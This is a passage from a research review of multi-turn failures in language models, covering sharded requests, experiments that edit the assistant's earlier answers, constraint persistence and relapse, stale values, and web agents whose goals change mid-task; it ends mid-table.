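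The self-training method in *Found in Conversation* closed more of the gap, at least on its own tests. It trains the model on example replies that hold off. Chen and colleagues normally used examples written by GPT-4o-mini, but Llama-3.1-8B reached almost the same sharded score with examples it had written itself (70.1%, compared with 71.7%). The tests have only about 100 requests per task, and each of these scores is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

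These results all come from small models. *SeDT* (2026) also points out a practical drawback: developers need suitable training data and have to retrain every new model.

### Newer models

The models in the original experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The paper won one of two Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in April 2026. The award committee discussed the models' age, which was already a concern, but judged that the method and conclusions still applied to current models (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*).

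The Decoder reported on a rerun by Laban's team that mostly supports the committee. Models from GPT-5 onward still lost about a third of their performance on average, although the loss had shrunk, most clearly in programming.

Not every system does worse when a request comes in pieces. *SCB* (2026) ran a sharded test on five systems that listen and reply in speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview did best on complete requests, with 85.0%, but fell to 55.0% on sharded ones. GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% on complete requests, 76.6% on sharded ones, and 81.6% when it received all the pieces at once. Another system, LEGO, scored 77.5% in all three conditions. A developer who chose among the commercial systems by their scores on complete requests would have picked Gemini, even though GPT-4o Realtime did better when the request came in pieces, as it often does in conversation.

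Tests with other designs also find that newer models do worse later in a conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Chat performs worse in longer conversations than on single messages. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an agent uses tools to answer an opening request and then two follow-ups that depend on what came before. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest throughout, but its score fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. The decline across models ranged from about 2 to 16 points. Each follow-up is a new request rather than a missing piece of the first, so this is not a sharded test. Some of the decline may also come from the grading, because the LLM judge isn't shown what the agent's tools returned for earlier requests and may be unable to identify the source of a correct fact that the agent reuses.

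## Experiments that edit the assistant's earlier answers

In the pastry conversation, Llama-3.1-8B invented a chocolate croissant, which stayed in its input until the end. Sharding therefore splits the request into pieces and also puts the model's early guesses into the assistant history. To separate these two effects, researchers take a finished conversation, keep the user's messages, change or remove the assistant's answers, and have the model write its final answer again. If the new answer is better, the model's earlier answers probably made the original one worse.

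The method can't show what would have happened with a live user. Someone who wrote "there was no croissant" was reacting to an answer that the edit removed, and would probably have written something else after a different one.

### Replacing every answer

Li and colleagues applied this method to their rerun of the sharded test, which used 627 requests and six kinds of task. The loss from sharding ranged from 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 0.224 (Qwen3-14B). The researchers scored only the last answer in each conversation, whereas Laban and colleagues had counted the best one. Sharding lowered scores for function calls and database queries in all five models, and it affected summaries least.

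They then replaced every answer except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last one again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain is only about a seventh of the average loss from sharding.

The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. The net gain is smaller than those percentages suggest because there were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with, so the replacement made about two conversations fail for every three it fixed.

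DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149, while the other four models' scores rose by about 0.07 on average. Scores rose by 0.223 on function calls and fell by 0.133 on Python code. The average effect across the five tasks other than function calls was about −0.01.

### Ruling out length and luck

Replacing long answers with one word also shortens the conversation, and models may do better with less text. Li and colleagues therefore tested a second version, which repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original answer. On 264 conversations, the short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. Length therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, although the long version matched the original answers in words rather than tokens, and repeating one word so many times is unusual in a conversation.

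Luck is harder to rule out, because a conversation that went badly may go better on a second attempt even with no edit. To measure this, the researchers had Qwen3-14B write the final answer again in 40 of its conversations, with the history unchanged. The edited versions beat these plain reruns by 0.358 with the short replacement and 0.367 with the long one. Both gains are far above 0.027, probably because the sample favours conversations that had gone wrong. The results show that editing can do more than rerunning, but not how much it would help in a typical conversation.

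### Why function calls gain and code loses

The scoring may explain part of the gain on function calls. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), which uses the same tasks, notes that these requests need a list of calls, such as one weather lookup for each of several cities. A model that has already written the first call may reasonably leave it out of its last message, but the program scores only that message. Replacing the earlier calls with "Acknowledged" may make the model more likely to write out the whole list.

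This probably isn't the full explanation. In that project, GPT-5-mini was instructed to repeat every call, and removing its earlier answers still raised its score from 34.8% to 82.6% on 23 difficult cases. However, the model may not have followed the instruction.

Li and colleagues don't explain the loss on code. It may occur because earlier answers preserve details missing from the user's messages. Sharded programming requests don't always make clear that the program should be a function with certain inputs, and a model that got this right early on can copy it later. When *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* stated the required form in the instructions, removing earlier answers helped with code too, raising GPT-5-mini's score from 15.8% to 73.7% on 19 difficult cases. The comparison is only suggestive because the model was different and the requests were harder.

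Li and colleagues also capped each answer at 1,000 tokens. A model that has to start again at the end may need more tokens than one that can revise an earlier program, so the cap could cut its answer short.

### Replacing one answer at a time

Li and colleagues replaced the assistant's answers one by one to find out which ones matter. After each replacement, they fed in the remaining user messages and had the model answer them again. They selected 237 conversations from 977 in which sharding had clearly lowered the score, and got 1,440 usable replays.

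In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement raised the final score. But each conversation offered about six chances to improve the score, and if a plain rerun fixed the result 10% of the time, six independent reruns would fix it at least once 47% of the time. Of the individual replacements, 31.5% raised the score, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% lowered it. A failed program or maths answer can't score any lower, so all the drops occurred on table captions and summaries, where roughly a third of the replacements lowered the score.

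A second control compared edited conversations with plain reruns from the same point. Across 219 replays with Qwen3-14B, the edit improved 57 results and worsened 35, for an average gain of 0.085. Individual effects were somewhat unstable. When 60 of the strongest edits were repeated twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

### The same test with video

Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with questions about videos in *The Cost of Conversation*. A model saw 24 frames and then received two to seven clues, one per turn, that identified an object or a moment. The clues had fixed wording and a fixed order, so a user simulator couldn't distort them. Deleting the model's earlier replies raised accuracy in all six models tested, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. In the four models with comparable scores for complete requests, this recovered only 27%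 to 83% of the accuracy lost by splitting the request across turns, so splitting seems to lower accuracy even without the earlier replies.

The researchers also planted wrong answers in the earlier replies. This cost GPT-4.1 only 2.2 points but cost Qwen3-VL-8B 28.9.

Replacing the replies with "Noted." helped four of the six models. But Kimi-VL-A3B fell from 20.8% to 7.9% because it copied "Noted." as its final answer to about two thirds of the questions. So a supposedly neutral replacement can also mislead a model, and "Acknowledged" may have had a similar effect on DeepSeek V3.2.

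With video, researchers can also test what the final answer depends on. Suresh and colleagues greyed out either the frames that showed the relevant events or the same number of other frames. Across seven models, hiding the relevant frames lowered scores by 15.0 points more than hiding the others when the request was given in full, but by only 5.7 points more when it was given in pieces. When the researchers deleted the models' earlier replies, the difference rose back to 13.7 points. The models used the video less when their own earlier replies were in the input.

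### Real conversations

In all these tests, the user's messages together contain the whole request. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) instead used 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges each, from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM. Four models answered each user message after the first, once with the full history and once with each of several reduced versions. GPT-5 then judged which answer was better.

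| What the model saw before the latest message | Models whose answer quality held up |
|---|---|
| The user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each answer | 3 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange | 3 of 4 |
| The user's messages, with a placeholder for each answer | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

"Held up" is a generous standard here, because it includes results modestly worse than those with the full history. The earlier answers also came from the original chatbots, so the models were not given their own answers. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with each model's own answers in the history, two of the smaller models did better with placeholders, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers with the full history.

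Removing answers often does little harm because many messages don't depend on them. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that made sense on their own. Others were follow-ups with enough detail for the model to answer from the user's messages alone. But to respond to a complaint such as "the second one is not working", the model needs the answer that contained the second one.

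Earlier answers also caused errors in later ones. In one conversation, GPT-5.2 wrote code to plot data with a method called UMAP. When the user asked for a different method, t-SNE, the model kept a setting from the UMAP code that Huang and colleagues judged incompatible. With the earlier answers removed, it left that setting out. An LLM judge found this kind of harmful carry-over in 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2 (14.3%).

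For 96 of these cases, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text or code of the same length, and the judge found no carry-over in any of them. This is further evidence that length isn't the cause, but the perfect result is unsurprising because a model can't repeat an error that is no longer in its input.

### When the history is necessary

Removing the assistant's earlier messages fails completely when they hold information that exists nowhere else. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports a test in which an agent diagnoses a customer's phone problem with software tools. Three models solved between 68% and 79% of the tasks with the full history. None solved any without the assistant's messages, which held the results of every check so far. The agent kept repeating its checks until it ran out of steps.

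Earlier answers can also help an assistant follow a constraint. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compares conversations containing good answers written by GPT-5.5 with copies that keep only the user's messages. In one group of tests, the good answers helped because they restated safety conditions that were easy to miss. In the dinner example, writing "all dishes are nut-free" in each version of the menu would remind the assistant of the constraint. In another group, models did better with either of these histories than with their own earlier answers, which suggests that their own answers had kept repeating outdated information.

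### Condensing and resetting the history

A practical remedy has to remove the assistant's bad guesses but keep what later turns need. *MT-OSC*, a system by Singh and colleagues, uses a second model to condense the conversation in the background after every four exchanges. Worked examples show this model when to keep the user's exact words and when to drop a turn. A rule cancels the condensing when the user has supplied a lot of text and the answers keep returning to the same material.

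The system cut the history by up to 72% in conversations with ten exchanges. Accuracy rose from 81.1% to 86.8% on function calls and from 83.5% to 84.8% on maths, but fell from 94.2% to 92.2% on a test of recalling earlier instructions. Across all ten datasets, the change in performance was not statistically significant. Not all of the gains can come from condensing, because scores on database queries rose by 2.5 points even though the average history there shrank only from 105 tokens to 104.

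Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, reset the conversation when the model becomes less certain. Their system calculates the average entropy of the model's word choices in each answer:

H<sub>t</sub> = −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> P<sub>i</sub>(v) log P<sub>i</sub>(v)

Here n is the number of tokens in answer t, and P<sub>i</sub>(v) is the probability the model gave to token v at position i. If H<sub>t</sub> exceeds H<sub>t−1</sub> by more than a set threshold, the model rewrites the user's messages as one prompt and answers it in a new conversation.

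With this method, five models scored on average 56.6% higher, in relative terms, than in ordinary sharded conversations. GPT-4o's score rose from 42.3 to 95.7 on database queries and from 61.3 to 76.3 on code. Khalid and colleagues took the lower figures from Laban's published results instead of rerunning the test, so some of the gain may come from differences in set-up. Timing the resets by entropy worked better than resetting every five pieces. On function calls, Llama-3.1-8B gained 12.5 points with entropy-based timing and 8.5 with the fixed schedule, which used more resets.

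AC3, the system introduced in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, checks the assistant's work before resetting:

1. A separate model reads only the user's messages and writes out the full request.
2. It compares the assistant's answers with that request and lists what is right and what is wrong.
3. If it finds a problem, software replaces the conversation with the written request, the work judged correct and the user's latest message.

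In the first step, the model must not see the assistant's answers. In a version that showed them to the model and added its analysis to the conversation instead of resetting it, accuracy on difficult maths problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% scored with no intervention. Wrong answers in the conversation can evidently mislead the model reviewing it too.

The researchers compared several remedies on the same 107 database requests, with GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant.

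| What the assistant received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full conversation | 56.1% |
| A faithful summary, updated every turn | 53.3% |
| History condensed by their copy of MT-OSC | 60.7% |
| The user's messages joined into one | 63.6% |
| The user's messages only | 69.2% |
| AC3's reset | 75.7% |

The summary did no better than the full conversation, since a faithful summary keeps the assistant's wrong answers. MT-OSC changed only 6 of the 107 conversations because most were too short to trigger it, so this is hardly a test of condensing. AC3 did best here, but on the phone-support tasks its most cautious version scored 7 to 12 points below the full history. AC3 also needs two or three extra model calls each time it checks a conversation.

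Training can avoid that drawback. Zheng and colleagues' method improved Qwen2.5-7B's answers in sharded conversations and changed its score on complete requests by at most 2.3 points on any task.

### Predicting which answers to drop

Ideally, software would remove only the harmful answers, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them in advance. Li and colleagues found that an answer's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicts whether replacing it will help. In Qwen3-14B, replacements that helped tended to change the network's later states more than those that made no difference. But that change can be measured only after trying the replacement. The amount of attention the model gave an answer didn't distinguish the two groups.

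Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the full history would produce a better answer. It used the conversation's text, its length and the type of request, and reached an F1 score of only 0.61. Combined with a penalty for long histories, it kept over 99% of the full history's performance with 87% of the tokens, a useful but small saving.

AC3 isn't selective either. In one test, its reset kept only 5 of 66 passages from the assistant's answers, and the passages it removed were no more harmful on average than the ones it kept.

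## Tests of constraints that persist, change or are withdrawn

In a sharded conversation, everything the user writes stays true. But people also set rules they expect the assistant to keep following, such as "no nuts in anything you suggest", and later change or drop some of them. To test this, researchers have to score many answers in a row, because an assistant may follow a rule in its first answer but no longer follow it by its thirtieth.

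### The same rule over fifty messages

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test with conversations of 50 user messages. A language model extracted the constraints from a public collection of a million real conversations held in 2023, and three LLM judges filtered the results. A constraint stayed in the pool only if it suited most tasks, models rarely met it by accident, and the judges usually agreed on whether an answer met it. The 1,446 that remained include "Don't use any pronouns" and "Speak in a Shakespearean style". Many look like experiments by people trying out a new chatbot, so the pool is probably not typical of the constraints people set in their work.

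A simulated user then asks 50 everyday questions, none of which depends on an earlier answer. The constraints come with the first question or at set points later. An LLM judge checks every answer, which counts as correct only if it meets all the active constraints. The table shows how many percentage points the share of correct answers fell between the first answer and the fiftieth.

| What the user does | Average drop, 11 models | Drop for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
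|---|---|---|
| Sets one constraint at the start | 26 | 10.5 |
| Sets three constraints at the start | 38 | 24 |
| Replaces the constraint every ten messages | 23 | 11.5 |
| Adds a constraint every ten messages, up to three | 65 | 40 |
| Adds and replaces constraints at random | 27 | 9 |

The paper's abstract gives drops of 11%, 40% and 9%, which are percentage points, not relative losses. These are close to the figures for Gemini, the best model overall, and much smaller than the averages. With a single constraint, GLM-4.7-Flash was steadier than Gemini, losing only 4.5 points, while the small Gemma 3 4B lost 54.5. Each figure comes from comparing two answers in each of 200 conversations, so a difference of a few points could be chance.

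The judge's mistakes probably don't explain the decline. When Canaverde and colleagues gave the judge answers written to follow a constraint, it rejected 11.5% of them. These errors lower the scores, especially with three constraints, but they should affect early and late answers about equally.

The 65-point drop is hard to interpret because the first answer in those conversations has to meet one constraint and the last has to meet three. It is fairer to compare answers that all have to meet three. On these, models do worse when the user has added the constraints one at a time than when all three were there from the start. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new one. The earlier answers may also mislead the model, since they follow only the earlier constraints.

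When the user instead tells the model to forget all earlier rules and follow a new one, accuracy returns to about its starting level, even after 40 messages. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a rule it has just received. But after each replacement, accuracy often falls faster than it did at the start of the conversation, so length also seems to affect accuracy.

The software dropped the oldest messages when a conversation grew too long for a model, which could explain some of the decline. But in the conversations with random changes, accuracy fell by 27 points on average even though the user had stated every active constraint within the last 15 messages.

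### Why some tests find no decline

Xu and colleagues found no decline over four to ten user messages in ComplexIF. Their conversations were much shorter than those in *SEQUOR*, which tested no leading proprietary model, and their models were mostly stronger. They also scored only the final answer, after a strong model had written the earlier ones. In *SEQUOR*, each model continues from its own answers, so it may repeat its earlier mistakes.

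Conversation length seems to be a large part of the explanation. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a single lasting constraint and tested them at five points in the conversation. The models completed the task and obeyed the constraint 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. In a smaller but longer test, GPT-5.4 fell from 96.0% at turn 12 to 82.5% at turn 50, and DeepSeek V4 Flash fell from 100% to 95%.

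The performance of weak models can decline much sooner. In Varshney and Yadav's tests, Llama-3.1-8B met 88.7% of its active constraints in its first answer and 65.3% in its eighth. Constraints were also added and changed during those conversations, so the later answers were harder to get right.

Each time a model broke a rule, Zhu and Yuan made a copy of the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to list its instructions. The model could restate the broken rule in 70 of 79 cases. They conclude that the problem is usually in applying the rule rather than remembering it.

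The evidence for that conclusion is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the 79 failures. The main results are also hard to reconcile with a separate check, in which Gemini restated the rule in none of ten cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of ten. The breakdown by type of constraint conflicts with the overall results too. GPT-5.4-mini averages 89% across the types but scores 98.4% overall.

In a follow-up test of six models, none of them Gemini, the models could restate every numerical rule at turn 50 but followed only 79% of them. All five failures involved counting something in the answer. Better memory wouldn't fix these failures, because a model that can restate the limit but miscounts would have the same problem in a single message.

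### Failures in a row

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a test whose conversations have no fixed length. A simulated user can continue a topic, start a new one or go back to an old one, while adding, changing and removing constraints. The constraints come from 12 groups, and a request never has two from the same group because they would contradict each other. The conversation ends when the assistant fails three times in a row, which represents the user running out of patience.

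Conversations with GPT-5 lasted 19.3 exchanges on average, and the model met every active constraint in 14.1 of them. Its longest run of correct answers averaged 8.8. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 11.4 correct answers in 16.4 exchanges, and the other eight models gave between 3.9 and 7.2.

These figures imply that failures cluster. GPT-5 failed in 27% of exchanges. If failures were independent, three in a row would take about 68 exchanges on average, but the conversations lasted only 19. One likely reason is that a hard constraint stays active until the user changes it, so the model can fail on it repeatedly. Some conversations also accumulate more hard constraints than others. The clustering therefore doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next.

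Jia and colleagues also report that many conversations end around exchanges 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, which they take as a sign that models share a limit on the complexity they can handle. The test's rules may partly explain the early endings. No conversation can end before the third exchange, so those in which the assistant can't handle the opening request will end at about that point.

Both *SEQUOR* and EvolIF score only the active constraints, so if a user wrote "forget the table", an assistant could keep producing tables and its score would not drop.

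### Keeping track of what no longer applies

To measure relapse, a test also needs a record of the constraints that have stopped applying. Varshney and Yadav define the state of the conversation after turn t as a pair of sets:

S<sub>t</sub> = (A<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>)

A<sub>t</sub> contains the active constraints, and R<sub>t</sub> contains those that the user has withdrawn or replaced. Adding a constraint puts it in A. Withdrawing one moves it from A to R. Changing one moves the old version to R and puts the new version in A. If the user brings back a withdrawn constraint, it returns to A. Here is the dinner request with one change of each kind:

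| User's message | Active (A) | Withdrawn or replaced (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | eight people, under 200 euros, no nuts, ready by seven, table | none |
| "My brother is vegetarian" | eight people, under 200 euros, no nuts, ready by seven, table, vegetarian option | none |
| "Make it ten people" | ten people, under 200 euros, no nuts, ready by seven, table, vegetarian option | eight people |
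| "Forget the table" | ten people, under 200 euros, no nuts, ready by seven, vegetarian option | eight people, table |

Persistence is the share of A that an answer meets. Relapse is the share of R that the answer still meets, leaving out constraints that a correct answer might meet anyway.

Suppose the next answer is a table of dishes for ten that cost 215 euros in total but are otherwise fine. It meets four of the five active constraints, so persistence is 80%. Relapse is 100%, because the answer still uses a table, which is the only constraint in R that counts once the old number of guests is left out. An assistant can therefore do well on persistence but badly on relapse.

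### Relapse grows with the number of rules

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, measured relapse in Python programming, where it is easy to check. The user asks for a program and adds two, five or eight requirements, each to include an empty function with a particular name. After some unrelated messages, the user withdraws one of these requirements. A script checks whether the final program still defines that function. A model is unlikely to define it by accident, because the function serves no purpose.

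Qwen3-8B included the withdrawn function in 1.1% of programs when there had been two requirements, 23.8% when there had been five and 40.3% when there had been eight. Occasionally the function appeared beside a comment saying it had been removed, so a model's account of its changes isn't reliable evidence that it made them. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never included the withdrawn function in about 600 programs each.

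Zhu calls this failure "revocation inertia", which suggests a habit, but the model wrote only one program, at the end of the conversation, so it had no earlier answers to imitate. Relapse was also about as common immediately after the withdrawal as several turns later. The model may instead fail because it has to leave out one function from a list of very similar ones, which gets harder as the list grows. If so, "forget the table" should be easier to obey than these results suggest, because the dinner request has only one rule about form.

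Zhu's system, ReBIND, prevents relapse with a *ledger*, a record of the constraints kept outside the model:

1. The ledger stores each constraint with a program that can check it.
2. When the user withdraws a constraint, the ledger keeps the entry but marks it as no longer in force.
3. Before the model answers, software writes a fresh request that contains only the constraints still in force.
4. The model answers this request instead of the original conversation.

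Qwen3-8B never relapsed in 2,968 programs written this way, but the method used about 1.5 times as many tokens, and 7 to 11% of the programs had formatting errors that stopped the checker from reading them. With a simpler method, in which software flagged any withdrawn requirement the draft still met and let the model try again, the relapse rate was 2.5%, compared with 25.0% when the software couldn't detect relapse.

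The conversations followed scripts whose constraints people had labelled and checked, so the test did not include the error-prone step of extracting constraints from ordinary messages.

### Training a model to keep its own list

Varshney and Yadav tried to teach the model to keep the record itself. Without training, Llama-3.1-8B almost never listed the current constraints correctly. They trained it in three stages:

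1. The model learned from scripted conversations to write out the active and withdrawn constraints, and to answer when given a correct list.
2. It wrote its own lists and answers for new conversations. Training continued on the cases where the list was exactly right and the answer met every active constraint without relapsing.
3. It received pairs of its own answers to the same conversation. In most pairs, one answer obeyed a withdrawn rule and the other was correct. Training made the correct answer more likely.

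The table shows results for new conversations with types of constraint that were included in the model's training. A conversation succeeds only if every answer meets all the active constraints and none relapses.

| | List exactly right | Persistence | Relapse | Conversations that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | no list | 79.5% | 11.0% | 27.5% |
| After two stages | 91.6% | 93.7% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
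| After three stages | 89.3% | 90.4% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

After two stages of training, the model usually noted correctly in its list of rules that a rule no longer applied, but it was more than twice as likely to obey a withdrawn rule as before training. Varshney and Yadav explain that the second stage removes bad answers from the training data, so the model never learns to avoid them. The third stage teaches the model the contrast between good and bad answers. This made it much less likely to obey withdrawn rules, while its lists stayed about as accurate, so the improvement came from the model acting on its list more reliably.

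Two control experiments support this explanation. In a harder test that included unfamiliar types of constraint, relapse was 24.6% after two stages and 9.4% after three. When the researchers randomly swapped the good and bad labels in half of the pairs, relapse was 24.2%, almost the same as after two stages. When the bad answers broke only active constraints, relapse rose to 28.4%.

Even ordinary training on single messages with constraints raised the relapse rate from 13.0% to 16.4%, which suggests that teaching a model to follow constraints can also make it follow ones that no longer apply. If that holds for larger models, developers who train only on constraints that never change may be increasing relapse without noticing.

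The full method lowered the model's score on IFEval, the test of checkable constraints in single messages, from 72.5% to 66.0%. Averaging the trained network with the original one recovered most of this loss, but relapse rose back to roughly its original level. On the harder test, the lists were right only half the time, and 63% of conversations still contained at least one error.

### Should a reminder mention the withdrawn rules?

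Software that keeps a ledger of constraints can give the model only the active ones, or it can also list those that have been withdrawn. Varshney and Yadav tested both options on the untrained Llama model, using a ledger that was always correct. Relapse was 13.0% without a ledger and 14.8% with only the active constraints listed. It rose to 38.0% when the ledger also listed the withdrawn constraints, under a heading with an instruction not to follow them. Varshney and Yadav conclude that any prominent mention of a withdrawn constraint makes a model of this size more likely to follow it.

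Zhu found the opposite with Qwen3-8B. A one-sentence note that the user had withdrawn a requirement lowered relapse from 13.5% to 8.7%, while relapse was 14.0% with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The experiments differ in the model, the kind of task and the language of the conversation, which was Chinese in Zhu's test. The number of withdrawn rules may matter too, since one sentence about one function is easier to interpret than a growing list of things to avoid. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

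A note that gave a positive replacement for the withdrawn requirement worked even better, with a relapse rate of 4.7%. For the dinner, the user would write "give me the plan as a short paragraph" instead of "forget the table". This comparison was exploratory, but users lose nothing by following the advice.

Stronger models seldom need the help. In a stress test, Zhu and Yuan gave seven models five cases each in which the user changed or withdrew a rule, for example by asking for answers to end in "DONE" instead of "END".

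| What the model received | Answers that obeyed the old rule |
|---|---|
| The conversation only | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
| The conversation and an outdated ledger | 26 of 35 (74.3%) |
| The conversation and an updated ledger | 0 of 35 |

With so few cases, the true rate without a ledger could be anything from almost zero to about 15%, but the effect of the outdated ledger is far too large to be chance. The models had a user's message that changed the rule and a ledger that listed the old version as active. Most of them followed the ledger, but given that conflict, this isn't clearly a failure of the models.

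These results suggest that a ledger helps only if it misses fewer than about 4% of changes. If an outdated ledger leads to relapse 74.3% of the time and an updated one never does, missing 3.9% of changes produces a relapse rate of 2.9%, the same as having no ledger, and missing more makes relapse more common. Varshney and Yadav's trained model wrote lists that were wrong about 10% of the time even with familiar constraints, though not every error would leave a withdrawn rule in force.

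A correct ledger can still help a model keep following a constraint. In another test, Zhu and Yuan restated the active constraint at every turn, checked each answer and allowed up to two retries. These steps raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at turn 12 from 54.0% to 78.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 88.0% to 96.0%. The constraint never changed in this test, so the ledger couldn't become outdated.

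### How an old value wins

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler version of the problem, in which the user gives a value, changes it one or more times and then asks for its current value. In one conversation, the user's preferred way of learning changes from visual to reading, but Qwen2.5-7B still answers "visual". The researchers call this *stale binding*. It isn't quite the same as relapse, because the model only has to report the value, not write an answer that respects it.

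Repeated changes caused the errors, not long text alone. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfect on long prompts without changes, but its accuracy fell as the number of old values grew. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right item. GPT-4o stayed accurate with more old values, but after 256 it gave an outdated answer to 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could reason briefly first. GPT-5 answered all 36 correctly.

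The position of the old value can also affect whether a model uses it. Guo and colleagues took conversations that repeated an old preference, clearly marked as out of date, and moved the repetition closer to the question. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o gave none in either version.

To test whether the model had lost the new value, researchers trained a probe to read it from the network's internal state. Even when the model answered with an old value, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. With randomly shuffled labels, the figures were between 3% and 7%. The information was therefore still in the network, although a probe can't show whether the model uses it.

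The researchers then looked at *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much weight to give each earlier part of the text. In a simplified network with one layer, they describe the contest between the current value and k old ones like this:

P(current) / P(any old value) = e<sup>s<sub>c</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>s<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>

Here s<sub>c</sub> is the attention score of the current value, s<sub>j</sub> is the score of old value j, and T controls how strongly the network favours high scores. The sum runs over all the old values. Suppose the current value gets three times as much weight as each old one. The model then picks the current value 75% of the time with one old value, 50% with three and 25% with nine, because the combined weight of the old values grows with their number.

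Measurements in real models fit this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. To test for cause and effect, Guo and colleagues paired 120 failed prompts with successful ones that had the same values in the same places. In the successful prompts, the earlier values belonged to items with other names, so they didn't compete with the current value. They then copied the attention keys of the old values, which determine how well those values match the question, from the successful runs into the failed ones. This closed 49% of the gap between failure and success. Copying the key of the current value made the result worse.

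Shifting the model's attention towards the current value also corrected answers, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%. A version with a fixed setting barely helped Qwen2.5-14B, raising its accuracy from 40.5% to 41.7%, whereas a plain reminder of the current value raised it to 98.5%. Both methods relied on software that had already computed the correct value, so the results are more useful as evidence about the cause of the error than as a remedy.

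Newer models still often fail when the current state depends on a long chain of changes. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 warehouse slots, and asked about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Opus answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other 22 responses were cut off at the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. Tracking thousands of dependent moves is very different from noticing that a user has changed the number of guests, so these scores are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary edits.

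A test with revised purchasing and scheduling constraints is closer to the dinner plan. Four reasoning models each chose the best option for 88 to 95 of the 96 prompts. The remaining responses were invalid, cut short or lost to a service failure.

### Goals that change during a task

An agent may have done part of the work by the time the user changes the request. If it has already ordered food for eight, "make it ten people" means it must change that order or place a second one, as well as revise the plan. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work on websites and changes their goals partway through. Each change arrives when the agent reaches a set stage, such as seeing the first list of flights. An earlier benchmark, InterruptBench, also interrupts web agents with additions, changes and withdrawals, but it times them by how far the agent is through its sequence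 of actions, so two agents can receive the same message at different stages of the work.

The 181 tasks contain three kinds of change. The user may add a constraint, such as nonstop flights only, or replace one, for example by asking for an overnight flight instead of a daytime one. The user may also attach a condition, such as accepting an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over 150 dollars more. The agent then has to check the prices, because the conversation alone doesn't show which constraint is active.

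| Model | Constraints met, average per task | Tasks with every constraint met | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 50.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 24.9 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also helped build the tasks and judged the results, which may partly explain its narrow lead in completed tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol took the fewest steps. If an agent stops before reaching a stage that triggers a change, the constraints in that change count as unmet, so the agent is penalized for both the unfinished task and the unmet constraints.

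Zhang and colleagues also had an LLM judge assess each agent's steps right after a change. It found that all five agents responded appropriately 67% to 69% of the time. An agent may still correct itself later, but these rates are far lower than in Zhu and Yuan's stress test, where 33 of 35 answers written without a ledger (94%) followed the user's change. The models in that test only had to write text, while a web agent also has to find the right controls and undo earlier choices.

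The amount of work mattered more than the kind of change. Every model scored lower on the tasks with about ten constraints than on those with about five. On the shorter tasks, four of the five models did worse with some other kind of change than with conditional changes. Delivering changes during the task had mixed effects overall, so changing goals probably explain only part of the low success rates.

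Rewriting the instructions after a change improved both quality and efficiency when the browser was left as it was, but resetting the browser made results worse. Rewriting removes outdated instructions, while a reset discards work the agent still needs, such as completed searches and forms.

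## Tests of references to earlier turns

People who want part of a plan changed rarely describe it in full. They point to it with a follow-up reference, which can take several forms:

| Kind | Example | What the assistant has to find |
|---|---|---|
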